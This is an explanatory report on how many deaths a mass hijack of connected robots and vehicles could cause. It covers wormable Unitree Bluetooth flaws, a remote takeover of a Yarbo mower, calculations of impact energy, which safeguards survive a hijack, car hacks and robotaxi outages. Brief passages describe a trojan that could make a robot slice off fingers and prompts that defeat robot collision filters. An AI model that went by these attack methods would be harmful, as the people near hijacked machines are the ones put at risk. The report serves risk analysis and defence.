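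Suppose a warehouse holds 100 vulnerable robots, all within radio range of one another, and each infected robot infects another every ten minutes. The number of infected robots would double every ten minutes, so one infected robot could lead to the whole group being infected in about 70 minutes. The same infection could not spread in a house with one robot, because there would be no other robot to infect. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why the layout of the fleet matters as much as the flaw. Even a fast infection stops at the edge of the warehouse unless a robot, a phone or a network connection carries it to another site.

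Makris and another researcher, Kevin Finisterre, disclosed a flaw of this kind, UniPwn, in September 2025. It is the flaw in Unitree's wireless set-up that Recorded Future described. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* lists the affected machines as the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The researchers called the flaw wormable because an infected robot could search for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and compromise them automatically. They found that the flaw gave root access, but the self-spreading "robot botnet" was a prediction based on that finding. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that spread in practice would depend on how owners had configured, patched and operated their machines.

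In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, another Bluetooth attack, on the educational version of the G1. Modern Robotics reports that the robot accepted set-up messages from anyone nearby, without pairing or a password. Combined with other flaws, this gave an attacker root access to the computer that controls the robot's movement. Laflamme also describes his attack as wormable, and tested it on two robots in one room. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026) says that it is unclear how far an attack would spread from robot to robot in practice, but that the possibility is hard to ignore where dozens of these robots work close together.

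In another demonstration, at the GEEKCon security event in Shanghai in 2025, a team took over a humanoid with voice commands and then used it to infect a second one over short-range radio, according to press reports. The second robot had no internet connection, so disconnecting a robot from the internet doesn't protect it from an infected one nearby. But the infection spread only once, from one robot to another, at an event where the team could prepare both machines. A worm has to spread many times, on robots whose software and surroundings the attacker hasn't chosen.

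UniBLEed also relied partly on the internet. Unitree's cloud service would give a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer, without checking that the customer owned the robot. Unitree added that check in the summer of 2026, within about two months of Laflamme's report and before he published the attack. The company could therefore block one step of a Bluetooth attack without updating any of the robots. UniPwn would have been harder to stop centrally, since TechRadar describes it as relying partly on hardcoded keys, which are built into the software. Replacing those requires an update on each machine.

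Fixing the robots themselves took longer. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported that no verified firmware fix for UniBLEed had been found as of 28 August. Modern Robotics later reported that Unitree had released one on 1 September that reportedly blocked the attack, though Laflamme had not checked it himself.

Without an update, owners can still stop a robot worm by switching robots off, moving them apart or, if the design allows it, disabling the radio. An attacker also has less control over a worm than over a cloud attack, because infected robots without an internet connection can't receive new commands remotely and would have to follow instructions the attacker wrote beforehand.

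### Why an attacker would rarely get every machine

A flaw may affect only some models or versions. UniBLEed worked on the educational G1 with firmware up to version 1.5.2, and the PolyScope flaw affected version 5 of that software. But a maker often uses the same code in several products. UniPwn affected four Unitree models, and tokay0 used the certificate from one Shark vacuum to take control of a different model. Counting the models in a fleet can therefore make it look more varied than it is, and it is more useful to count how many of them share the vulnerable part.

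Machines also have to be switched on and connected for an attacker to reach them. In the Shark test, 44 percent replied over a whole day, so fewer may have been reachable at any one moment. A mower may spend the winter in a shed, but a docked vacuum stays powered and connected when it isn't cleaning, and an attacker may be able to wake it.

Once a mobile robot leaves its charger, its battery limits how long it can do harm. Walking robots typically run for a few hours at most, and less under heavy loads. An arm bolted to a factory floor runs on mains power, so it has no such limit, but it can't move to where people are.

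Keeping a robot offline protects it from a cloud attack but also delays security fixes. Yarbo told owners they could disconnect their robots without losing their warranty, but asked them to reconnect briefly to receive the security update. If an owner ignored the request, the robot would have kept the flaw and been safe only while it stayed offline.

A partial repair can also leave a fleet exposed. After the first round of fixes, Yarbo was still replacing its remaining shared credentials. Yarbo later said that each machine now had its own certificate and that users could send commands only to machines they owned or had permission to use. Customers had to install the new firmware and app to get the full benefit. These are the company's own accounts. Hollister wrote in *Here is Yarbo's promise to fix the robot mower* (2026) that Makris had not yet been able to check the first repairs when Yarbo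 announced them.

Since a maker can often send a repair as fast as an attacker can send a command, the outcome depends on who acts first and how long the robots need to do harm. If a machine is already moving fast among people, a single command could injure somebody before the maker knows about the attack. If it first has to leave its dock, find a person and approach them, the maker has more time to shut down the service and people nearby have more time to get out of the way. The catastrophic-risk view is therefore more plausible for machines that are dangerous during normal use than for those an attacker must first manoeuvre into a dangerous position.

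### How many robots are in service

N differs enormously between kinds of robot, and the available figures don't all measure the same thing. In the table below, the figures for industrial robots come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) report *World Robotics 2025*. The market-research firms IDC and Omdia estimated shipments of vacuums and humanoids, and the bank Goldman Sachs made the humanoid forecast in 2024. Shipments are sales in one year, so they leave out older machines still in use and include new ones that may be sitting in a warehouse.

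| Kind of robot | Count | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | About 4.66 million in operation at the end of 2024 (IFR) | More than 700,000 new installations in 2028 (IFR) |
| Robot vacuums | About 20.6 million shipped in 2024 (IDC) | None included |
| Humanoids | About 13,000 shipped in 2025 (Omdia) | More than 250,000 shipped in 2030 (Goldman Sachs) |
| Quadrupeds | Probably tens of thousands in service (rough estimate) | None included |
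| Robot mowers | No total; about 337,000 accounts exposed at one maker, Mammotion (Olivier) | None included |

The IFR's count of industrial robots grew by 9 percent in 2024. At that rate, about 7.8 million would be in operation by the end of 2030, though this is a simple extrapolation, not an IFR forecast. These robots come from many makers, and a large share work behind fences on factory networks, so the total is a poor guide to how many an attacker could hijack together.

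The size of a fleet attack depends on how many machines share a flaw, which is usually far fewer than all the machines of that type. Robots Asia's *Unitree G1 Humanoid*, an undated reseller page, claims that Unitree shipped more than 5,500 G1s in under two years. If that is roughly right, a flaw that gave an attacker control of every G1 would still give them fewer machines than the Yarbo flaw, and less than one percent of the number of Shark vacuums that answered tokay0's probe.

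So far, the flaws with the widest reach have been in household machines such as robot vacuums, which can do little physical harm. Humanoids could do more, but there are still few of them. If an attacker hijacked all 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, fifty deaths would require one for every 260 machines, and ten million would require about 770 per machine. With the 250,000 forecast for 2030, 3,000 deaths would require about one for every 83 machines. Such an attack would still be difficult because it would need a single flaw that gives access to every maker's robots, but there could be enough humanoids by then to kill thousands of people.

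## What a hijacked robot can do to a person

Whether hijacked humanoids could kill one person for every 83 machines depends on d, the number of deaths each machine causes before it is stopped. Robots can hurt people by striking, crushing, cutting or burning them. *Robot hazards* describes two early factory deaths, neither of which involved an attacker. In 1979 an arm that fetched parts at a Ford casting plant in Michigan struck Robert Williams on the head and killed him instantly. In 1981 an arm at a Kawasaki plant in Japan killed Kenji Urada by pinning him against another machine. A hijacked arm could kill in the same ways.

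### Mass, speed and room to escape

A moving object carries kinetic energy:

E = ½mv²

Here m is the mass in kilograms, v is the speed in metres per second and E is the energy in joules. Doubling the mass doubles the energy, but doubling the speed quadruples it. Lenovo's *Overview of DaystarBot* lists one legged robot that weighs 68.5 kg and moves at up to 1.6 m/s, and another that weighs about 30 kg and reaches 2.5 m/s. At their top speeds, the lighter robot has slightly more energy.

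Only part of this energy goes into a person who is free to move, because the blow also pushes them away. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people, estimates the part that does with a second formula:

Ec = ½ × mM/(m + M) × v²

M is the effective mass of the body part (40 kg for the chest). The table below applies both formulas. The mower's weight comes from Yarbo's *Lawn Mower Module* and its speed from Yarbo's specifications for the base unit. The figures for the vacuum, humanoid, drone and industrial arm are round-number examples, not the specifications of particular products.

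| Machine | Moving mass | Speed | Energy carried | Energy into a free-standing person's chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | 4 kg | 0.3 m/s | 0.2 J | 0.2 J |
| Yarbo with mower | 90 kg | 0.6 m/s | 16 J | 5 J |
| Small humanoid | 35 kg | 2 m/s | 70 J | 37 J |
| Lenovo's heavier legged robot | 68.5 kg | 1.6 m/s | 88 J | 32 J |
| Lenovo's lighter legged robot | 30 kg | 2.5 m/s | 94 J | 54 J |
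| Camera drone | 1 kg | 20 m/s | 200 J | 195 J |
| Large industrial arm with load | 200 kg | 2 m/s | 400 J | 67 J |

The arm carries nearly six times as much energy as the humanoid but delivers less than twice as much to the chest. A machine moving at 2 m/s can't deliver more than 80 joules to a chest that is free to move, however heavy the machine is. The drone's figure is probably too high, since a drone tends to break or glance off. For comparison, a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h carries about 145,000 joules.

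When a robot knocks someone over, the fall may injure them more than the robot does. An adult's head weighs roughly 4.5 kg and hits the floor with about 70 joules after falling 1.6 metres, even without the weight of the body behind it. A healthy person may only get a bruise, but a frail one can break a hip or die of a head injury. Children sometimes escape serious injury, as in a case *Robot hazards* describes, where a 300-pound security robot knocked down a 16-month-old in a Californian shopping centre and kept moving.

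When the victim has a wall, a floor or another machine behind them, their body can't move away, so the danger depends on how hard the robot pushes and for how long. Urada died after being trapped this way. An arm that can lift 200 kg must be able to exert about 2,000 newtons, even when it moves slowly. Yarbo rates its mower for 35-degree slopes, and the treads have to push with about 500 newtons to climb one.

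Sharp tools need far less energy to do serious harm. STIHL's *RMI 632 PC*, an ordinary robot mower weighing 14 kg, cuts a strip 28 cm wide and turns its blades at 3,150 revolutions per minute. If the blade tips trace a circle as wide as the strip, they move at about 46 m/s, or 166 km/h, even when the mower itself moves slowly. A robot arm can do serious harm with a kitchen knife at walking pace. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* that a trojan like the one in *MuTRAP* could make a robot slice off fingers. Hot tools are similar. *Robot hazards* lists burns to patients' tissue among the malfunctions of surgical robots.

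### What the force limits measure

ISO/TS 15066 sets limits on how hard a robot may press on or bump into each part of the body. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons of steady squeezing, about the weight of 14 kg. A brief bump may reach twice that, 280 newtons. The specification treats the chest as a spring with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, so the limit for a bump can be converted into energy:

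E = F²/2k = 280² / (2 × 25,000) ≈ 1.6 joules

Of the machines in the table, only the vacuum stays below this level. The mower reaches about three times the level, the small humanoid more than 20 times and the industrial arm more than 40 times.

These ratios overstate the danger, because the limits are based on the point where contact starts to hurt, so that people can work beside a robot all day without injury. The limit for the forehead is 130 newtons, whereas breaking a skull takes about 2,000 newtons at the temple and 4,000 at the forehead. A robot that exceeds a limit threefold may cause a bruise. A robot that stays within the limits can still injure someone if it is holding a blade, and the limits were not designed for children.

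In its 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO included much of this material. The new version also addresses cybersecurity where a break-in could affect safety, which the older version largely ignored. But it doesn't cover robots outside industry, such as robot mowers or household humanoids. Perlo and colleagues argue more broadly that current rules for robots are poorly suited to machines that act with great autonomy and keep learning after they leave the factory.

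### Which safeguards survive a hijack

A hostile command has to get past several safeguards before it injures anybody. If an attacker takes over the main computer, whether each safeguard still works depends mostly on where it is located.

| Safeguard | After an attacker takes over the main computer |
|---|---|
| Speed and torque limits set on that computer | The attacker can probably change them |
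| Limits in a separate motor controller | They hold, unless the attacker can reprogram that controller too |
| Collision filter running on the main computer | The attacker can probably switch it off |
| Independent stop | It works if somebody or something triggers it |
| Fence that cuts the power when opened | It protects people who use the gate or stay outside |
| Strength of the motors, size of the battery | No software can raise them |
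| People nearby | They can run, push back or pull the plug, if they are able to |

Limiting a motor's torque, or turning force, limits how hard a joint can push. A robot often runs well below what its motors can do, so an attacker who removes the software limits may make it stronger and faster than its owner has ever seen it.

A collision filter, also called a safety filter, is a program that checks each planned movement and alters it just enough to avoid hitting something. Industry is interested in these filters because they come with mathematical guarantees. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, found that the guarantees hold only when the filter's settings suit the task and surroundings, and that nobody has a general method for choosing those settings. The researchers used requests that any ordinary user could make to defeat all seven filter methods they tested and to make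 a real Unitree G1 collide with something while it worked.

That result is a reason not to rely on a filter alone, even for a robot that nobody has hijacked. The attack is weaker than a hijack, though, because the attacker can't steer the robot freely and a collision may not hurt anyone. An intruder with the full control of the G1's computer that Modern Robotics describes probably wouldn't have to trick the filter.

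An independent stop is much harder to defeat remotely. In a good one, pressing the button opens a circuit that cuts power to the motors without going through the main computer. Makris's account of the Yarbo mower shows that a big red button may not be such a stop. *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026) describes ThreeHalves, a four-legged robot more than six feet tall that its Californian maker, Satyress, has pictured with chainsaws. According to the company, brakes and locking pins immobilise the robot when a system fails, and anyone can stop it by piercing its air tanks. If that is true, a hijacker could not disable this last method through software.

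Stopping a humanoid can also be dangerous, because a walking robot usually falls over when it loses power. If a 70 kg humanoid collapses and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, roughly seven times its kinetic energy when walking at 1.5 m/s. Pressing the stop button while a child is next to the robot may therefore injure the child.

A fence works well as long as people stay outside it. The one at Urada's plant would have cut the power if he had opened it, but he apparently jumped over. People who program or repair an arm have to go inside, so they rely on other protections. The usual rules limit the arm to 250 millimetres per second while somebody is teaching it and require it to stop when they let go of a handheld switch. A hijacker might get around the speed limit if it exists only in ordinary software. The switch should still work if the maker wired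 it to a separate safety circuit, and a repair worker who has locked off the power is safe from any command.

Bystanders may be the most underrated safeguard against a hijacked robot. An alert adult walks at about 1.4 m/s, more than twice the Yarbo's top speed, and can easily step out of its way, but a toddler, a sleeping person or a patient in bed can't. It also matters whether anyone is there to help. After the arm at the Ford plant killed Williams, it kept working for 30 minutes before his colleagues found him.

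### The mower test

Some robots are unsafe around people even when nobody has hijacked them. In *Mova LiDAX Pro 800 Review*, Davis (2026) found that a robot mower avoided obstacles so poorly that it could be a safety hazard. In *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, Ulanoff (2026) describes a video of a humanoid accidentally kicking a child in the chest. An attacker who hijacks machines like these may therefore have few working safeguards to disable.

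In the best-known physical test of a hijacked robot, carried out for The Verge in May 2026, Hollister lay down in the path of the Yarbo mower that Makris was controlling from nearly 6,000 miles away. One aim was to find out whether obstacle avoidance would stop the mower, but it climbed up his chest and pinned him to the ground until Makris reversed it.

As a precaution, the two men didn't run the blades, and Makris drove the mower backwards so that the treads would reach Hollister first. The test shows that a stranger on another continent could drive a heavy machine onto a person, but not that the blades would have cut him. Yarbo advertises obstacle avoidance all around the machine, along with cameras, ultrasonic sensors and a three-stage bumper, and some of these might have reacted differently if the mower had been moving forwards. Many robot mowers also stop their blades when something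 lifts or tilts them. It is unknown whether Yarbo's would have done so, or whether Makris could have prevented it.

Hollister estimated that about a hundred pounds of the machine was on top of him, a force of some 445 newtons. That is more than three times the limit for steady pressure on the chest, yet Futurism's *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man* reports that he wasn't harmed. The treads spread the load, and the machine was on him only briefly. The same weight on a small child, or on anyone's chest for several minutes, could stop them from breathing.

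The claim that a hijacker can undo the mower's emergency stop rests on Makris's account. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* repeats the claim, but it summarises his findings and doesn't report a second test. Yarbo's reply doesn't mention the emergency stop.

The result could have been far worse with the blades running. The mower has two discs with five blades each, which cut between 3 and 10 cm above the ground, so they could reach a hand, a foot or the face of somebody lying down. Yarbo's *Lawn Mower Pro Module (Y Series)* describes a stronger version with a peak power of 2,500 watts and optional straight blades. According to Gear Culture's *Yarbo M Series*, the newer models are also faster, travelling at about 1 m/s with the mower attached. That is still slower than most people walk, but it would nearly triple the kinetic energy of a machine of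 the same weight, to 45 joules.

### The claims about Figure's humanoids

Claims about a much stronger machine come from a lawsuit against Figure AI, an American company that makes humanoid robots. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued on 21 November 2025, claiming that it had fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

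His complaint says the F.02 model's impacts in tests were twenty times higher than the threshold of pain (Landymore, *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*). He also claimed that the force was more than double what it takes to break an adult's skull (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). The complaint also describes a near miss, according to the law firm DDG. A robot reportedly gashed a steel door as well. Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired*, puts the gash at a quarter of an inch, while Robotics & Automation News puts it at three quarters.

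Figure denies wrongdoing. It said it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would contest his allegations in court. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* notes that Gruendel had publicly praised Figure's "safety-forward approach" in June 2025, although his post was about the robot's battery rather than the strength of its arms.

The claims are physically plausible. Twenty times the forehead limit in ISO/TS 15066 would be 2,600 newtons, enough to break the skull at the temple. Twice the force needed for a fracture would require a higher starting threshold or a different point of impact, and nobody can check that without the test data. A humanoid's arm can move much faster than the robot walks, so the 70 joules in the table don't include the full energy of a punch. A 3 kg forearm swinging at 5 m/s adds almost 40 joules, concentrated in an area the size of a fist.

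If Gruendel is right, the tests matter even more for security than for everyday safety. Figure could respond to them by capping the robot's force in software, but a hijacker who can remove the cap could use the motors' full strength.

### What one machine could do before somebody stops it

A hijacked vacuum could trip someone on the stairs, but it could hardly kill anyone by running into them. A battery fire at night is the more serious possibility. To start one, an attacker would probably have to defeat the battery's own protection circuit, and nothing in the DJI and Shark research suggests that anyone could. Whether anyone can is worth testing, because even one death per 10,000 machines would mean many deaths in a fleet the size of Shark's.

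A camera drone that hit someone in the head at full speed could blind them or fracture their skull. The crash would usually wreck the drone, so a single unarmed drone is unlikely to hurt more than one person.

A large mower could maim a person and might kill a small child or somebody lying on the grass. Almost anyone else could walk away from it. The hijacker would then have to find another victim outdoors, in view of neighbours, before the battery ran out after about three and a half hours, so most hijacked mowers would probably hurt nobody.

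An industrial arm is strong enough to kill with one movement, but it can't leave its base and usually nobody is within reach. If somebody is, one death is plausible, and so is a second if a colleague rushes in to help before cutting the power. A collaborative robot is weaker but nearly always has somebody beside it. It is more likely to break bones than to kill, unless it is holding something sharp or hot or traps a person's head.

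Humanoids are the hardest of these machines to judge because they can follow people, open some doors and pick up a knife. Several adults could probably overpower a 35 kg model or knock it over. A 70 kg model with its force limits removed could kill somebody with a blow to the head, and in a nursing home at night it might kill several people before staff stopped it. Few humanoids work in such places, and current models still fall over easily, so the average would be far below one death per machine. One death for every 83 humanoids is physically possible, but only if the attacker could make thousands of them find and attack people competently. For the humanoids shipped in 2025 to kill ten million people, each would have to kill 770, far more than a robot could kill with its own hands.

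## Hijacked cars and lorries

Of the machines already in use, hijackers could most plausibly kill large numbers of people with cars and lorries. A 1,500 kg car at 100 km/h has about 580,000 joules of kinetic energy, some 6,000 times as much as either of Lenovo's legged robots, and a loaded 36-tonne lorry at 90 km/h has about 11 million. A hijacker wouldn't have to look for victims, because a moving car has its driver inside and other road users are often a few metres away. The fleets are also much larger than those of humanoid robots. A large carmaker sells more cars in the United States in two days than all the world's humanoid makers shipped in 2025.

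Cars also have protections that most robots lack. The driver may still be able to steer, brake or switch off the engine, and most people survive crashes thanks to seat belts, airbags and crumple zones. Hijacked cars could therefore cause far fewer than one death each on average, even at high speed.

### From the mobile network to the brakes

In many connected cars, the mobile-phone link leads to the head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen. Other computers control the engine, brakes, steering and airbags, and exchange messages over a Controller Area Network (CAN), a wiring standard from the 1980s. According to Consumer Watchdog's *Kill Switch*, CAN's designers gave no thought to security because an attacker at the time would have needed physical access to the car. A computer on a basic CAN can't tell which component sent a message, so an attacker who gets into the head unit may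 be able to send false commands to the brakes.

A gateway between the head unit and the critical computers is meant to prevent this by passing on only certain messages. For example, it might let the head unit read the car's speed but block any command to the brakes. Consumer Watchdog objects that a gateway is also software, with flaws that an attacker can find.

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of an unmodified Jeep Cherokee over the internet. From miles away, they shut down its engine while a journalist was driving it on a motorway, and later disabled its brakes, though the brake attack worked only at low speed. They got in through the radio and reached the engine and brakes over the car's internal network, the CAN bus. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles for a software update. The mobile operator Sprint also blocked the route on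 its network, which protected owners who hadn't installed the update. A year later the pair interfered with the same Jeep's steering and acceleration at higher speeds, but by then they had to plug a laptop into the car.

Gateways have not always stopped attackers. In 2016 Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, got past one in a Tesla Model S and operated the brakes remotely. In April 2025 the security company PCAutomotive reported that its researchers had broken into a 2020 Nissan Leaf over Bluetooth, kept their access through the mobile network and turned the steering wheel while the car was moving. The flaws they listed included poor filtering of messages between the car's internal networks. The attacker had to start within Bluetooth range, so this method could not take over every Leaf at once.

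The researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah found a flaw with far wider reach in Subaru's online service and made it public in January 2025. An employee website gave them access to the company's connected cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could unlock doors, start engines and look up a year of location history, but they didn't demonstrate control over steering or brakes. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in January 2026, the French company Synacktiv gained root access to a Tesla's entertainment system, but the attack required a USB connection.

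A mass attack would need the reach of the Subaru flaw and the control the researchers had over the Leaf. The Jeep flaw came closest to both, and no public demonstration from 2025 or 2026 appears to have gone further.

Lorries may be easier than cars to attack across brands, because makers of heavy vehicles use a common format for internal messages, SAE J1939. An attacker could reuse some commands that would need rewriting for each make of car. In 2024 researchers at Colorado State University broke into a lorry's electronic logging device over Wi-Fi from a nearby car and made the moving lorry slow down. These devices record how long drivers have worked, and US law requires them in many commercial lorries. The researchers warned that a worm could spread from one device to another.

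### The estimate of 3,000 deaths

The best-known estimate of the toll from a mass car hijack is Consumer Watchdog's, published in 2019 after five months of work with car-industry engineers whom it didn't name. In its scenario, an attacker spends weeks or months infecting cars with malware that activates at the same moment everywhere. The attack comes at 4 pm Pacific time on a weekday and disables brakes and airbags. The calculation has four inputs, applied here to the three million cars that a top carmaker sells in the United States each year:

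| Input | Value | Basis | Left from 3 million cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cars infected | 80% | Assumption | 2.4 million infected |
| Share on the road at that moment | 7% | National travel survey, 2009 | 168,000 moving |
| Share of those that crash | 80% | Assumption | 134,400 crashes |
| Deaths per crash | 1 in 200 | National crash statistics, 2016 | 672 deaths |

These inputs give about 670 deaths, or one for every 4,500 vulnerable cars. Consumer Watchdog then says that ordinary crash statistics leave out malicious intent, disabled airbags and overwhelmed emergency services, and that it is "reasonable to assume" the rate could rise to one death per 1,000 cars, which gives the headline figure of 3,000. It offers no data for this step, which multiplies the result by about 4.5.

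In the toll formula, N is 3 million, f is 0.8 and x is 0.07. The value of d is 0.004 in the first calculation and about 0.018 in the second. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the original inputs | Deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 670 |
| All cars infected | 840 |
| All infected cars on the road crash | 840 |
| One death per 45 crashes | 3,000 |
| Six model years share the flaw (18 million cars) | 4,000 |
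| Only 1% of cars infected | 8 |

With the other inputs unchanged, the death toll would rise from 670 to 3,000 only if one crash in 45 killed somebody, instead of one in 200. This could happen if the hijacker made cars accelerate on fast roads. Disabling the airbags wouldn't be enough by itself. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that frontal airbags cut drivers' deaths in frontal crashes by 29%, so disabling them would raise the death rate in those crashes by about 40%, far less than the 350% increase needed.

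Some details of the scenario suggest fewer deaths. Rush-hour traffic is often slow, and 4 pm on the Pacific coast is 7 pm in New York, after the worst of the rush. The calculation also counts each crashing car as a separate crash, although two hijacked cars may well hit each other.

The infection rate is even less certain than the deadliness of the crashes. Nobody has shown that an attacker could hide working malware in 80% of a carmaker's fleet for weeks, and if only 1% were infected, the toll would fall to single figures. But if the infection did succeed, the toll could be well above 3,000 if several model years shared the same flaw. Consumer Watchdog notes that major redesigns happen only every four to six years. At Consumer Watchdog's higher death rate, 18 million vulnerable cars would mean 18,000 deaths.

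In SecurityWeek's *Connected Cars Could be a Threat to National Security, Group Claims*, Gloria Bergquist of the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers replied that carmakers already design vehicles with security features, and suggested that Consumer Watchdog was trying to generate hype before a hacking conference. Her reported reply didn't address the arithmetic. Dmitry Kurbatov of Positive Technologies pointed out that the known car hacks were organised laboratory tests rather than real incidents. This is a reasonable objection to calling an attack inevitable, but it has little bearing on the toll if one succeeded.

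Consumer Watchdog proposed a 50-cent switch that would let drivers disconnect their cars from the internet. David Barzilai of the car-security company Karamba agreed that any model could be hacked with enough time and resources, but said an attacker could disable the switch too. SecurityWeek noted that disconnecting a car wouldn't stop malware already installed in it. The switch would be more useful after an attack, when millions of owners would need a safe way to start driving again.

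### When the cars only stop

A hijacker who can't make cars crash may still be able to make them stop. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (2019), Vivek, Yanni and colleagues at Georgia Tech and the company Multiscale Systems simulated traffic on a three-lane road, then stopped a random selection of the cars while the others tried to drive around them. Across the range of conditions they tested, traffic stopped completely in about 85% of the runs.

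The reason is geometric. Stationary cars close a road when they happen to line up across all its lanes with no gap wide enough for another car to slip through. Mathematicians call this percolation, the point at which scattered pieces join into an unbroken chain. The researchers' formula for the probability that a road is blocked is:

P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)^(ℓ−1) × (2 − s/L)^(ℓ−1)]^((L × ρ)^ℓ)

Here L is the length of the road, ℓ is the number of lanes and ρ is the number of disabled cars per kilometre in each lane. The smallest gap that another car can use to change lanes is s, which the researchers set at 14 metres, or two car lengths in dense traffic.

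If one kilometre of a two-lane road has six disabled cars in each lane, there are 36 ways to pair a car in one lane with a car in the other. Each pair has a 2.8% chance of being close enough together to close the road, so the chance that at least one pair closes it is about 64%. Adding a third lane lowers this to about 15%, because three cars, one in each lane, must then be close together. But with 13 disabled cars per lane, the three-lane road has an 82% chance of being blocked.

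The researchers then applied the formula to every street in Manhattan. At about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, the network broke into separate pieces, and far fewer junctions had access to hospitals and fire stations. That density is about 10% of the cars that would fit bumper to bumper, or 30% of those on the road in moderate traffic. At 20 per kilometre of lane, almost every road was blocked. With fewer than about 2,500 disabled cars in total, more than 95% of the network stayed open, although in one run 2,500 cars closed over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

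Vivek and colleagues calculate that disabling all the cars of any one of the four largest makes during rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of splitting the city. That estimate is too high for a single flaw, because it includes old cars with no internet connection. The model also leaves out drivers who push a dead car aside and police who let ambulances use the pavement, but it doesn't count the traffic jams that would build up behind the stopped cars either. The authors suggest dividing the cars' communications among separate networks. With 20 networks of equal size, hacking one would split the city less than 10% of the time.

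Their paper gives no death toll, but research on marathons gives some idea of how blocked roads affect patients. In *Delays in Emergency Care and Mortality during Major U.S. Marathons* (2017), Anupam Jena and colleagues studied older Americans admitted to hospital with a heart attack or cardiac arrest. Of those admitted on the day of a local marathon, 28.2% died within 30 days, compared with 24.9% of those admitted on other days. Morning ambulance journeys took 4.4 minutes longer on marathon days.

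That is about three extra deaths for every 100 patients. If a city-wide blockage had the same effect on 300 such patients, about ten more would die, and longer delays would presumably kill more. At that rate, a blockage would have to affect about 90,000 patients to cause 3,000 deaths. Stopping the cars could kill people who were never near one, but probably not thousands unless the blockage lasted a long time or happened during another disaster, such as an earthquake or a large fire.

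### Robotaxis that stopped together

Fleets of self-driving taxis have already stopped together several times without an attacker. The largest case was in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of the city and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road.

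The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages, citing data that Waymo submitted to the state regulator. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* adds that they lasted at least two minutes. Some cars must have stopped more than once, because Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, puts Waymo's fleet in the city at 800 to 1,000. Some accounts misreport the stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

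This was enough to disrupt emergency services. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so crews might have had to move them in a particular order.

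None of these accounts mentions a death. The city also did not split into isolated areas, which is roughly what the Georgia Tech model would predict for fewer than 1,000 cars, although San Francisco's streets differ from Manhattan's. The dark traffic lights caused part of the congestion, so it is hard to say how much the cars contributed.

An outage in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 was closer to what a malicious stop command might do. More than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, froze at the same time, some on elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police blamed a "system failure", according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Wang (2026) writes in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that no injuries were reported, although videos showed other vehicles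 rear-ending some of the cars.

The lack of injuries is encouraging, but 100 cars are too few to show that stopping cars in traffic is safe. When something happens zero times in 100 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. A rate of one death per 1,000 stopped cars would probably have caused no deaths in Wuhan, but it could kill thousands if millions of cars were stopped. The Wuhan cars only stopped, so they provide no evidence about cars that accelerate or lose their brakes.

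Advance warning makes a large difference because the operator can take cars off the road. Before a storm flooded San Francisco in November 2026, Waymo reduced the number of cars on the road, and it later suspended the service. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026) reports that the mayor counted at least five stranded cars. One passenger waited half an hour before remote staff moved her car to the right-hand lane. An attacker would strike without warning and might also lock out the staff who normally move stuck cars, whereas during the 2025 blackout Waymo could still order its fleet to pull over and park.

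San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, has warned that many stalled cars could block emergency crews in a real emergency (Hatlestad, *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, 2026). Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). The public can't easily check how well they would cope, because Waymo has kept much of its data on the length and location of stoppages confidential.

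### Vehicle numbers and rules

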